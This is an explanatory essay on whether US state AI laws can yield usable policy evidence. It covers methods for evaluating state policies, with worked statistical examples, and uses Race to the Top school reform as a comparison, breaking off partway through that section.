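# Can US state experiments with AI produce usable evidence, or only a patchwork of rules?

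## What is the "laboratories of democracy" argument, and what have states done about AI?

US states write most of the rules on many subjects, including schools, policing, insurance and medicine, and those rules differ from state to state. The "laboratories of democracy" argument holds that these differences are a strength because one state can try a policy while others watch, and they can copy it if it works. People now make this argument about artificial intelligence. States have passed more than 300 AI laws since the start of 2024, while Congress has yet to pass a general one.

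The "laboratories of democracy" slogan leaves out that someone has to find out whether a policy worked, and soon enough to help the next state. Usable evidence here means a credible finding about what a policy caused, available early enough to guide another government's decision. A state experiment is any policy that one state tries and others do not, whether or not anyone set it up to be measurable.

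### An ice plant in Oklahoma City

The argument goes back to *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, a 1932 Supreme Court case. In 1925 Oklahoma had declared making and selling ice a public business, like supplying gas or water, and required anyone entering it to get a licence from a state commission. The commission could refuse if existing firms already met local demand. The New State Ice Company, which had a licence and had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City, sued to stop Ernest Liebmann after he bought land there and began building an ice plant without a licence. The Court ruled six to two for Liebmann. It held that the ice trade was a private business, and that the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take liberty or property arbitrarily, protected his freedom to enter it.

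Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. Some people blamed the Depression on excessive competition and wanted licences like Oklahoma's across much of industry. Brandeis wrote that "nobody knows" whether they were right, and he objected that the Court was stopping states from finding out. He called it a happy feature of the federal system that one brave state could, "if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

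That sentence sets two conditions, that the state's own citizens choose the policy and that the rest of the country bears no risk if it goes wrong. Ice met the second condition about as well as any product could, because an Oklahoma licence affected who sold ice in Oklahoma City but had almost no effect in Ohio.

Brandeis did not require states to measure the results of their experiments, and in his own case the law's effect was disputed. The ice company's lawyers argued that the industry had noticeably improved since 1925 and that the law deserved most of the credit. Liebmann's lawyers replied that the firms could have made the same improvements before the law. An officer of the national trade association had testified that ice consumption per person rose from 712 pounds in 1919 to 1,157 pounds in 1929, a period that began six years before the law. Settling the dispute would have required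 comparing Oklahoma with a similar state that had no ice law. Other states did not wait for that comparison. By the time Brandeis wrote, Arkansas had passed a similar act, and legislators in Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, New York and Texas had introduced bills.

The Court never overruled the decision, but later rulings that recognise broad legislative power have in effect superseded it, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*. Brandeis's view that states have the power to experiment has therefore prevailed. For AI, the remaining dispute is over his factual premise that one state's experiment does not affect the others.

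### Making rules for AI, and using it

States make rules for the companies and people who build or use AI, and they also use it themselves, in schools, agencies and public clinics and on the roads. Discussions of "state AI experiments" often don't distinguish the two. *Technology Federalism* (Scott Kohler, 2025), a survey for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives examples of both. Florida made a rule requiring certain political advertisements made with AI to carry a disclosure. Pennsylvania's governor ordered state agencies to test AI for bias and protect privacy when they use it, and New York launched Empire AI, a $400 million project with local universities and foundations to build a computing centre for public-interest research.

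Utah tries to combine the two activities. A 2024 law there created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "Learning Laboratory", a regulatory sandbox in which firms can test products for a limited time under relaxed rules and state supervision. Banta (2026) reported in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* that officials study the tests to see where the state might need more regulation.

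The rules divide further into two kinds, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. Development rules govern how companies train and release AI models, while use rules govern what people and organisations in the state do with AI. Law professor Kevin Frazier's usual example of a use rule, given in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025), is a school district's policy on when teachers may use AI. It binds the school community and cannot change the underlying model. Laws that limit how health insurers use AI to handle claims are also use rules.

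The clearest rules on AI development concern frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which legislators usually define by the computing power used to train them. In 2025 California and New York enacted laws that require developers of these models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious safety incidents. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that also requires independent audits, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

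The division matters because of spillover, the effect of one state's policy on people or firms in other states. *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (Frazier, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, contrasts AI with pork production. In 2023 the Supreme Court let stand a California law on how farmers must raise pigs whose meat they sell in the state. A producer could comply by keeping a separate herd for California, but an AI developer cannot do a separate training run for one state, because each run takes months and a vast amount of computing. The developer trains one model, and if one state's law changes the training, customers in every state get the changed model.

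The reach of this argument is less clear than Frazier suggests. It fits a law that dictates how to train a model, but it fits a law requiring a published safety plan and incident reports much less well, because a company can publish and report without changing the model, and anyone in any state can read what it publishes. Some laws fall in between. Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems put duties on both developers and the businesses that deploy their systems. Frazier's draft federal statute would settle such cases by a requirement's primary effect, which would leave a lot of room for argument in court.

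### How much law, and on what

No official body counts state AI legislation, so totals vary by source. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by Scott Babwah Brennen (2026), director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counts laws on data centres separately. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* (2025) includes bills that failed.

| Count | Period | Bills introduced | AI laws enacted | States enacting them |
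|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 State of State AI Policy* | All of 2024 | 634 | 99 | – |
| *2025 State of State AI Policy* | All of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | – |
| Brennen | 2025, to 1 July | – | 121 | 39 |
| Brennen | All of 2025 | – | 159 | 46 |
| Brennen | 2026, to 1 July | – | 109 | 29 |

The 2026 figure will rise, because ten of the 21 states without a new AI law on 1 July were still in session. California, one of the ten, has since enacted several, so the number of states is at least 30. The fall from 39 states to 29 at the same date is still large. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have caused some of it, because the White House has campaigned against state AI laws since late 2025, but he found no simple pattern by party or by the federal broadband money a state stood to lose. By July, 61% of the states where Republicans hold the governorship and both chambers had enacted an AI law, compared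 with 69% of the states that Democrats control.

The number of state AI bills is a poor guide to the burden on companies. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, counts more than 1,500 bills in 45 states that year. Only about one bill in eight became law in 2025, according to MultiState's figures.

The content of state AI laws has also shifted. In the first half of 2026, fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots (programs that act as a friend or partner), eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Most built on laws that California and New York had passed the year before, requiring warnings that the chatbot is not human and safeguards on self-harm and on sexual content involving minors. At least six laws restricted health insurers' use of AI. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado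 pioneered, nearly vanished, and Colorado cut back its own. Only California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at frontier developers, apart from a narrow whistleblower provision in Connecticut. The objection that one state's rule changes the model everyone uses therefore applies to only a small share of state AI laws, though these have the most reach.

### Are states good laboratories for AI?

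In June 2025, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah and former sales manager at Google, opposed a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. He told KSL NewsRadio's *Inside Sources* (2025) that states are "laboratories for innovation" in policy and that Congress should follow Utah's lead by building a framework instead of imposing a freeze. He says legislators can coordinate to avoid fifty different sets of rules, and he co-chairs a national task force of younger state lawmakers for that purpose. In 2026 he sponsored a frontier-model bill much like California's. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after a White House letter called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

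Kohler favours the states' role more than any particular law. He writes of their "canonical role as laboratories of democracy" and describes them as regulators of first resort where Congress is slow, but he calls the whole development "neither wholly good nor bad". In his best example of states learning from each other, Connecticut senator James Maroney convened more than 100 legislators from over two dozen states to work out common rules on AI. Connecticut's draft on discrimination became the template for Colorado's 2024 act, but Connecticut's own bill failed that year under threat of a veto. Colorado therefore copied a text that no state had tried, and has since delayed and narrowed its act. Sharing the draft was useful, but nobody had yet learned what effects the rule would have.

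Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) also defends state regulation for its "speed and locality." It answers the complaint about compliance by noting that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have long coped with local rules.

Adam Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, takes the opposite view. He is a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and wants Congress to preempt, or override, state rules on frontier models. He argues that the laboratory ideal fails when one or two large states in effect set the standard for the whole country. He would still let states keep their general consumer-protection and civil-rights laws, regulate AI in policing, schools and elections, and run sandboxes. Three Democratic governors, of Colorado, Connecticut and New York, have also publicly worried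 about each state going its own way.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology firms, makes the patchwork complaint that state rules differ enough to burden anyone who must follow several at once. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a summary of the group's annual review, reports that companies operating across state lines face varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards, and that the group wants a consistent national approach.

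Opponents of state AI laws tend to complain both that California sets the rules for other states and that state laws create a patchwork, but these complaints are in tension. If every company follows California's rule everywhere, there is no patchwork, and no unaffected state remains to show what would have happened without the rule. If companies run a different product or procedure in each state, there is a patchwork and California is not governing Texas, but researchers can compare states. It is then an open question whether what the comparison teaches is worth the compliance cost.

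Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, accepts much of Thierer's case on development rules and would leave them to the federal government. He agrees with Fiefia on use rules, provided that states run real experiments, which he says have a clear problem statement, a testable hypothesis, an intervention, data, analysis and ideally a replication. Most state laws have only the intervention. They also tend to stay in force whatever their results, so he wants sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. He gives California's frontier law some credit because it calls for regular reassessment of its definitions, and he says even that makes it an outlier. He wants the federal government to tie money or technical help to measurable outcomes and open data, and he proposes a national clearinghouse to collect the results.

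Fiefia points to Utah's institutions and Thierer to the burdens he expects from pending bills, but neither cites a measured result of a state AI law in these statements. Frazier's proviso, however, can be checked against history, because the federal government has already tried attaching money and conditions to state reform on a large scale.

### Why school reform is a good test

From 2009 the federal government offered states money for education reform through a competition called Race to the Top. It later offered waivers, meaning permission to depart from a federal rule, usually with conditions. In return, states changed how they evaluated teachers, set academic standards and dealt with failing schools. Most states took part in some way, and they started at different times, so researchers can compare them. They can also use the same measure for every state, because samples of pupils in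 each one sit the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test of reading and mathematics, normally every two years. More than a decade has passed, which is long enough for researchers to find errors in early conclusions.

AI policy has none of these advantages yet. No common test measures the harm that chatbots do in Utah and in Ohio. Schools are therefore an easier test of the laboratory idea than AI. If fifty states with a common test and federal money struggled to learn what worked, states regulating AI will probably struggle too unless they go about it differently. Success in schools would be weaker evidence about AI, because AI policy lacks the conditions that helped.

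A state that adopts a reform to win a federal grant also does not fully meet Brandeis's first condition, because it has not chosen the reform entirely freely. On AI, the federal government has lately pushed against state action instead.

The comparison with schools is weakest on his second condition, because schools operate within a single state. When Tennessee changes how it grades its teachers, Kentucky's classrooms don't change, so Kentucky can serve as a comparison group. An AI model, however, is the same product in both states. The school record is therefore fairly relevant to rules on how AI is used and to states' own deployments, such as an AI tutor in a district's classrooms. It is much less relevant to a law about how a company in San Francisco trains a model that people in all fifty states will use.

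## When does a difference between states count as evidence?

To judge Frazier's list of what an experiment needs, suppose a state requires a doctor or pharmacist to approve every drug dose that an AI tool recommends in a hospital. The problem is that wrong doses injure patients, and the hypothesis is that human approval will cut those injuries by a fifth. The rule is the intervention. The data are counts of those injuries, which hospitals in states with and without the rule make in the same way before and after it takes effect. The analysis estimates how much of any fall in injuries the rule caused. For a replication, other states later adopt the same rule and see whether they get a similar result.

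Frazier says that laws with neither an expiry date nor a built-in check are "not really experiments at all". In *The Case for Private AI Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), he adds that states often lack good ways to review a rule after it takes effect, and that companies learn far more from their own policies than states do from theirs.

He is right about measurement, but an end date matters less for evidence than he suggests. Whether or not a law expires, researchers can evaluate it if someone collects the data and can't if nobody does. An end date mainly forces legislators to look at the results. It can also produce some evidence. If injuries fall when the rule begins and rise again when it lapses, the rule becomes a more likely explanation for both changes.

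In a controlled experiment, someone decides who gets the treatment and keeps everything else the same. Nobody does that for state AI laws, so Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* is wrong to describe the United States as running "a giant controlled experiment" in AI legislation. Researchers have to find a substitute for those controls.

### Finding out what would have happened anyway

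If dosing injuries fall after the hospital rule starts, the rule may be the cause, or the hospitals may have bought better AI tools that year. A before-and-after count cannot separate these explanations, which is a serious weakness in studying AI policy because the tools change every few months. The researcher therefore needs a comparison group of hospitals or states without the rule to show what would have happened anyway.

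The comparison misleads if states adopt the rule for a reason connected to the outcome. *Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025), a guide to evaluating state policies, points out that states with many overdose deaths are more likely to pass laws against overdoses. A simple comparison of death rates would then make the laws look harmful. A law can also look more effective than it is, because a state that legislates after an unusually bad year will probably have a more ordinary one next anyway.

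Random assignment removes this problem. If officials draw lots to decide which hospitals must follow the rule, the two groups will differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Legislatures don't draw lots to decide which states get a law, but a government can randomise within its own borders. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an algorithm in Northampton County's child-protection service, covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

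An earlier field experiment with a child-protection algorithm, *Better Together?* (2025), also found benefits, with fewer hospital admissions linked to maltreatment. The two experiments come close to the replication that Frazier asks for, although they measured different outcomes. Hospital admissions depend less on somebody noticing maltreatment and reporting it than later reports of maltreatment do, so the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

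Without random assignment, the usual substitute is difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose dosing errors per 10,000 prescriptions fall by 15, from 50 to 35, at hospitals in states with the dose rule, and by 8, from 40 to 32, at hospitals elsewhere. Assuming errors in the first group would also have fallen by 8 without the rule, the rule's estimated effect is the remaining fall of 7 errors per 10,000. The groups do not need to start at the same level. A nationwide event, such as the release of a better model, also cancels out as long as it affects both groups equally.

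The weak point is the assumption that errors in both groups would have fallen by the same amount without the rule. Researchers call this parallel trends, and they cannot test it directly because nobody can observe what would have happened in the adopting states without the rule. Similar trends in earlier years are reassuring but don't prove that the trends would have stayed similar. If the adopting states also had the hospitals that were quickest to buy better software, the software accounts for some of the 7.

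Economists have also worried about how studies treat states that adopt a policy in different years. The standard calculation uses early adopters as part of the comparison group for late ones. If the policy's effect is still growing in the early states, the late states look worse by comparison, and a helpful policy can even appear harmful. Newer methods avoid these comparisons. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) used AI agents to search 16,094 journal records and rerun 1,430 published estimates from 116 papers. The old and new results had a correlation of around 90%. Between 12% and 15% of comparisons changed sign, but many of those estimates were close to zero or too imprecise for the change to mean much. Hull puts the chance that the old method gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 0.7% to 2.4%. This is fairly reassuring for older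 studies of state policy, but it does not show that their comparison states were well chosen, because the new methods also depend on parallel trends.

The third design, regression discontinuity, uses a cut-off in the rule itself. Suppose the dose rule applies only to hospitals with at least 100 beds. Hospitals with 98 and 102 beds are similar, so a jump in error rates at 100 beds is probably the effect of the rule. *Evaluating the Health Impact of Large-Scale Public Policy Changes*, a review for public health researchers, groups this design with methods that use near-random differences in who a policy reaches to get around unmeasured differences. The result applies only near the cut-off, and the design fails if hospitals close a few beds to escape the rule. It also needs many cases on either side of the cut-off. State laws on frontier models have cut-offs in computing power, but too few companies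 train models near them for the design to work.

### One change at a time

Even with a good comparison group, a researcher can credit the wrong law, because states often pass several laws on the same problem at once. Florida introduced a database to monitor opioid prescriptions and stricter rules for pain clinics at nearly the same time, so a later fall in deaths there could be due to either. If a state passes a chatbot law, a school phone ban and new money for counsellors in one session, researchers will have the same trouble explaining any change in teenagers' mental health.

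Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies*, measured how far off an estimate of one law's effect can be when states also pass another. They took real opioid death rates for 50 states from 1999 to 2016, added the effects of two imaginary laws, and checked whether standard statistical models recovered the effect of the first. When the model ignored the second law, its estimate could be off by more than 85%, especially when states passed the two in quick succession. Including both laws in the model removed the bias, but the estimates became imprecise when the laws came close together, because only one of them applied for a short time. Of 145 opioid policy studies examined in an earlier review, 94 did not adjust for other laws.

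During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments changed many rules at once. Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues (2021), in *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, reviewed 36 peer-reviewed studies that tried to measure how pandemic policies, mostly stay-at-home orders, affected infections or deaths. Only four passed a set of basic design checks. Of the 27 studies that reviewers examined in detail, three dealt adequately with other changes happening at the same time. Researchers had plenty of data and a wide variety of policies to study, but they learned little about individual rules from these studies, largely because of how governments had introduced the rules.

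Laws with the same name may be different policies. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of prescription databases. Some states require doctors to check the database before prescribing an opioid, while others only require them to register for it, and studies suggest that the stricter version changes prescribing more. An analysis that treats all these states as having "a database law" combines two different policies. Identical statutes can also differ in practice if one state funds enforcement and another does not.

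Researchers can group similar laws to get more cases, but the average may then describe a policy that no state has. If they keep the laws separate, they may have only one state per policy. The variety that supporters of state laboratories value can therefore reduce how much researchers learn. They would learn more about a chatbot law from fourteen states that passed the same version than from fourteen states with their own definitions and penalties. An average effect also isn't a reliable estimate of what the law would do in Ohio, where the population and the other laws are different. Rubinstein and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible effects for each state, which is less precise but closer to what a legislator wants to know.

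All of these methods also assume that one state's policy does not affect outcomes in another. If a hospital chain applies the dose rule in every state where it operates, errors fall in the comparison states too, and the rule looks less effective than it is. This spillover is most extreme for rules on how companies train AI models. Companies that change their behaviour before a law takes effect cause a similar error, because the "before" figures then include some of the law's effect.

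### The same measure in every state

AI has no equivalent of the federal school tests, so researchers usually have to build a common measure themselves. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) did this for election laws in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed laws that ban deceptive AI-generated election content or require a label on it. The researchers gathered websites, emails and posts on X from a list of 12,977 candidates in elections from 2023 to 2025, and ran the same detection software on all of it. The software flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated.

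On a test set of 340 images, the image detector agreed with earlier labels 78% of the time, and most of its errors were missed AI images. But the software makes the same kinds of mistakes in Texas as in Vermont, so it measures differences between states better than it measures the total amount of AI content.

The result depended on the method of comparison. One model adjusted for party, incumbency and campaign money but only partly for lasting differences between states. In that model, there was about 15% more AI content among candidates covered by a ban than among those with no such law. In another, a form of difference-in-differences, candidates' use of AI showed no overall change once their own state's law was in force. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI content under a law, while candidates for state and local office showed no clear change. Gueorguieva and colleagues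 say that none of this is evidence that the laws changed what candidates did.

Another reason for caution is that the laws and the measure cover different things. Most of the laws apply only to "materially deceptive" content, and only for 30 to 120 days before an election. The software counts any AI-generated content, including a routine page on road repairs. A law could have stopped every deceptive video in a state without changing the measure much. The finding is therefore better evidence of whether such laws discourage AI in campaigns generally than of whether they prevent deception.

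Relying on the campaigns' own reports would have been worse. The researchers examined 505 posts with images that the software had flagged and found no disclosure on any of them. Across all the campaign websites, they found only one statement that the site contained AI content.

### How many incidents are enough

Many of the harms that worry legislators are rare, or rarely recorded, so chance can hide a real effect. Suppose AI dosing tools cause 100 recorded injuries a year nationwide, spread evenly across the 50 states. If ten states adopt the approval rule and it cuts injuries by 20%, their expected combined total falls from 20 a year to 16.

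If injuries happen independently of one another, a yearly count will typically differ from its expected value by about the square root of that value. When 20 injuries are expected, that is about 4.5, so a year with 16 is unremarkable even if the rule does nothing. The researcher therefore has to combine several years of data, and how many depends on two conventional standards. A 5% significance level means that if the rule does nothing, the test will wrongly find an effect no more than one time in twenty. Power of 80% means that if the rule really does cut injuries by 20%, the test will find the effect four times in five.

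The calculation is shorter with the square roots of the counts, because the square root of a count strays by about one half however large the count is. The two standards together require a gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 of these typical errors, which comes to 2.8 × 0.5 = 1.4. Let E be the number of injuries that the ten states would expect without the rule over the whole study. Then:

√E − √(0.8E) = 1.4

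The left side equals 0.1056 × √E, so √E is about 13.3 and E is about 176. At 20 injuries a year, it takes about 8.8 years to reach 176 injuries.

We can check the answer by working forwards. Without the rule, the expected number of injuries in the ten states over 8.8 years is 176, with a standard deviation of 13.3. A count below about 150 (176 − 1.96 × 13.3) would be statistically significant. With the rule, the expected number is 141, with a standard deviation of 11.9, so the count would fall below 150 about 78% of the time, close to the 80% required.

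The same formula gives the wait for other effects and for a state that acts alone:

| True cut in injuries | Injuries expected without the rule | Years if ten states adopt | Years if one state adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 745 | 37 | 373 |
| 20% | 176 | 9 | 88 |
| 30% | 74 | 4 | 37 |
| 50% | 23 | 1 | 11 |

If ten states adopt a rule that halves a rare harm, researchers can detect the effect fairly quickly. If the rule cuts the harm by a fifth, which most governments would call a success, hospitals will have replaced their AI tools several times before researchers can detect the effect. Under the 18-month limit that Frazier's draft federal bill would put on some state AI laws, researchers could reliably detect only a cut of nearly half or more across ten states.

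These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if the researcher knows exactly what would have happened without the rule. A researcher who has to estimate that from the other forty states needs about eleven years to detect a 20% cut. Differences between real states change over time, which adds far more noise than chance alone.

Noise can hide a policy's effect even on opioid deaths, which are much more common than the injuries in this example. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021), in *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model*, added imaginary policy effects to 18 years of real state death rates, thousands of times over, and counted how often common statistical models detected them. When 30 states adopted a policy that changed deaths by 25%, the standard population-weighted difference-in-differences model detected the effect at most 27% of the time. The best weighted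 model, which starts from each state's death rate in the previous year, detected it 73% of the time. When the effect was 5%, or about 700 deaths nationally, the linear models detected it 4% to 11% of the time. Even with the usual correction and at least five adopting states, the standard model also produced false positives in 9% to 17% of trials, against a target of 5%.

A study that finds no effect of a state AI law may simply have been too small to detect one. A researcher can get an answer sooner by counting something more common than injuries, such as wrong doses that a pharmacist catches in time, but must then show that reducing those errors also reduces injuries.

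### How better reporting can hide a success

So far we have assumed that every injury in the example is recorded. Now suppose that hospitals report only some injuries, and that the ten states' law requires human approval of doses and also requires hospitals to report injuries.

Suppose that before the law, 20 patients a year are injured in the ten states and hospitals report 30% of the cases, so the official record shows 6. After the law, injuries fall to 10 a year, but hospitals report 60% of them, so the record still shows 6. Anyone relying on the official figures would conclude that the law did nothing, although it halved the number of injuries.

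If the approval requirement had had no effect, true injuries would have stayed at 20 while recorded injuries doubled from 6 to 12, and the law would appear to have made hospitals more dangerous. A difference-in-differences comparison with other states wouldn't correct this, because reporting changed only in the states with the law.

The researcher needs a count that does not depend on the new reporting duty. Auditors could read a random sample of patient files from before and after the law, in both groups of states. Or a state could introduce the reporting duty a year or two before the safeguard, so that the "before" figures already include the better reporting. Both take planning, and with the second, legislators would have to leave a known harm alone in the meantime.

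Underreporting also delays results even when the reporting rate stays constant. If hospitals always report 30% of injuries, the ten states record 6 a year instead of 20, and it takes 29 years to collect the 176 reports needed to detect a 20% cut in injuries.

### What an unmeasured trial can still teach

A state that runs a policy without a comparison group can still learn from it when it is obvious what would have happened otherwise. If the dose rule makes pharmacists spend 40 minutes a day approving AI recommendations, the state can attribute that time to the rule without a control state, because without the rule there would be nothing to approve. It can measure and publish the hours. It can also find out whether the rule is workable, meaning that hospitals understand it, inspectors can check compliance, and people can tell which software counts as an AI tool.

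Gueorguieva and colleagues note that enforcing the election laws would require independent checks on campaign material, and that election boards often lack the technical capacity to do them. A state drafting a similar law can act on that now, without waiting to learn whether the existing laws reduce deception.

Companies' reactions can be informative for the same reason. If a company withdraws a product from one state on the day a law takes effect and keeps selling it everywhere else, the law is very likely the cause. A company's prediction before the vote that it will have to leave is weaker evidence, because the company has an interest in the outcome.

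A state can run a policy for years without producing evidence of whether it helps. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran an early warning system that used more than 40 pieces of information to score each pupil in grades six to nine on their risk of dropping out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no set guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. The system shows that a state can produce such scores for all its middle schools, but other states have no record of which responses, if any, kept pupils in school.

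## Did Race to the Top show which school reforms work?

Race to the Top led states to change their school policies quickly, but it did not show which changes helped pupils. Its official evaluators could not tell whether the programme as a whole had raised test scores, lowered them or made no difference. This is discouraging for the argument that states can serve as laboratories, because the programme had billions of dollars, a common national test and nearly every state taking part. Frazier's plan to tie federal money for state AI experiments to measurable outcomes could face the same problem.

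### How the competition worked

In February 2009, during a severe recession, President Barack Obama signed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a stimulus law that gave about $100 billion to education, including $4.35 billion for Race to the Top. Congress set only broad priorities and left the Department of Education to decide which policies to reward, how much each would count and how many states would win grants. Howell (2015), in *Results of President Obama's Race to the Top*, describes the design as almost entirely the department's work.

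Reviewers scored each application out of 500 points, based on what the state had already done and what it promised to do. The largest category, teachers and principals, was worth 138 points and included judging teachers partly by their pupils' test scores. The state's overall plan and record was worth 125, and academic standards and tests 70. The rest covered data systems, failing schools, charter schools (publicly funded schools that run themselves) and a few smaller items. A state could not apply if its law stopped officials from linking pupils' results to their teachers, and California and Maine changed their laws to qualify.

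Every state except Alaska, North Dakota, Texas and Vermont applied, as did the District of Columbia. Eighteen states and the District won grants. Tennessee and Delaware won in March 2010, and ten more winners followed in August. In December 2011, seven of the nine finalists that had lost in August received smaller grants. Awards ranged from $17 million each for Kentucky and Louisiana to $700 million each for Florida and New York. Tennessee's $500 million equalled about a tenth of its annual school budget. Winners could draw an eighth of their money at once and the rest as they met the goals and deadlines in a plan the department had approved.

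The competition did a lot to spread the Common Core, shared standards for what pupils should learn in English and mathematics. Adopting common standards counted towards the 70 points for standards and tests, and by spring 2013 most states had adopted the Common Core. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism, most states rushed to change their policies to qualify for the money, despite political conflict in some of them, and critics called the programme prescriptive and top-down.

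### How far the reforms spread

Howell, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, listed 33 policies that the competition encouraged. His team checked 13 of them only in the states' applications. For the other 20, they recorded whether each state and the District of Columbia had enacted the policy in each year from 2001 to 2014. They counted statutes and decisions by governors and state boards, but not proposals.

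States enacted about 10% of the policies on average between 2001 and 2008, and 68% between 2009 and 2014. By 2014 the 19 winners had enacted 88%, the 28 losing applicants 68%, and the four states that never applied 56%. Howell estimates that at the earlier pace, states would have needed several decades to enact as many.

Much of this happened in states that had received no money. Illinois passed a law on evaluating teachers before its first application, and several more reforms before it won $43 million in the last round. California passed a series of reforms, never won, and had not revoked any of them when Howell wrote. Alaska's education commissioner refused to apply, partly out of concern about federal power, but in 2012 the state decided that test results would count for 20% of a teacher's evaluation, rising later to 50%. Its governor defended the rule by pointing out that nearly 20 other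 states already gave test results a weight of at least 33%, and all of those states had entered the competition.

Howell gives three reasons for crediting the competition with the surge. Winning states led other states mainly on the policies the competition rewarded, and by much less on three similar policies that earned no points, such as tax credits for private-school scholarships. No other major federal initiative in 2009 or 2010 could explain the surge. And in a 2014 national survey, about a third of state legislators said the competition had a "massive" or "big" impact on education policy in their state, while 19% said it had none. Even in the four states that never applied, most legislators reported some influence.

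The comparison with unrewarded policies partly controls for a state's general enthusiasm for reform, though it covers only three policies. The argument from timing is strong for 2009 and 2010 but weaker for later years. After August 2011 states could also apply for waivers from the main federal school law, and the waivers promoted similar policies. By the 2012–13 school year, 11 of the 12 early winners had a waiver, along with six of the seven later winners and 19 of the 32 other states. Some of the reforms that Howell counted up to 2014 may therefore be due to the waivers.

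The peer-reviewed *Presidential Prescriptions for State Policy* (Howell and Magazinnik, 2017) added governors' annual speeches to the evidence and again concluded that the competition had increased adoption of reforms. Laws for intervening in failing schools began in New Jersey in 1989, and the competition was only one influence on them. *Race to the top and the diffusion of state education intervention policy*, which followed their spread up to 2019, found a link to the competition but stronger evidence that states had influenced one another. The sudden jump in adoption after 2009 is still hard to explain without the competition.

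States' own finances also affected how many reforms they adopted, since federal grants usually cover only part of a reform's cost. Howell and Magazinnik (2019), in *Financial Incentives in Vertical Diffusion*, found that states whose education budgets came through the recession largely intact adopted more of the reforms, especially those with large up-front costs. This makes the reforms harder to evaluate, because the states that adopted more of them also tended to have healthier school budgets, which could affect test scores on their own.

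### What the official evaluation found

Howell measured which policies states adopted, not whether they worked. The Department of Education's research arm commissioned a separate evaluation that also examined pupils' results, and Dragoset, Thomas and colleagues (2016) reported the findings in *Race to the Top*. The team interviewed state officials by telephone in 2012 and 2013 about their use of the practices that the competition promoted. All 50 states and the District of Columbia took part in the second round. The table shows the average share of promoted practices that officials reported using in spring 2013, in the areas where the early winners were significantly ahead.

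| Area | 12 early winners | 32 states without a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and tests | 72% | 46% |
| Failing schools | 65% | 53% |
| Charter schools | 61% | 41% |
| Teachers and principals | 37% | 20% |

The gaps amount to only one to three practices in most of these areas, and to about seven out of 39 on teachers and principals. There was no significant difference on data systems or on states' general capacity to run reforms. The seven later winners, which had less money and less time, were significantly ahead only on teachers and principals, with 33% against 20%.

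The winners had also been ahead on reform before the competition began. Dragoset and colleagues asked officials which of 12 practices on teachers and principals their states had used in 2007–08. Early winners reported 4.6 on average, and states that never won reported 2.7. The researchers found no significant difference between winners and other states in how much their overall use of the practices changed over time, and concluded that it was unclear whether the grants had influenced state policy.

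This seems to contradict Howell, who found the three groups of states almost level until 2008 and the winners well ahead by 2014. But Howell counted formal decisions, which leave a record, while the evaluators relied on officials' unchecked accounts. In 2012 some officials were recalling a school year that had ended four years earlier, and officials in winning states had a reason to report doing what the federal government had paid for. Howell's figures are therefore the better guide to what states enacted. Neither study measured how well anyone carried out the reforms.

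The studies all found that states without grants changed too. Dragoset and colleagues found that use of the promoted practices rose in all groups of states between 2007–08 and 2011–12, in the three areas where they had earlier data. They suggest that the competition itself may have changed policy in many states, including those that didn't win. If so, comparing winners with losers would miss much of its effect on policy.

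### One set of test scores, three conclusions

The evaluators measured effects on pupils with the National Assessment of Educational Progress because many states changed their own tests in the years after the awards. The new standards called for new tests, so a reform meant to raise achievement also interrupted the main local record of it.

The evaluators needed more years of national test results than they had. The only years before the first grants with results for every state were 2003, 2005, 2007 and 2009. In fourth-grade mathematics, the early winners started behind the states that never won but were catching up, and by 2007 they averaged 238 points against 240. They kept catching up after 2010, so the estimated effect of the grants depends on how much they would have caught up anyway.

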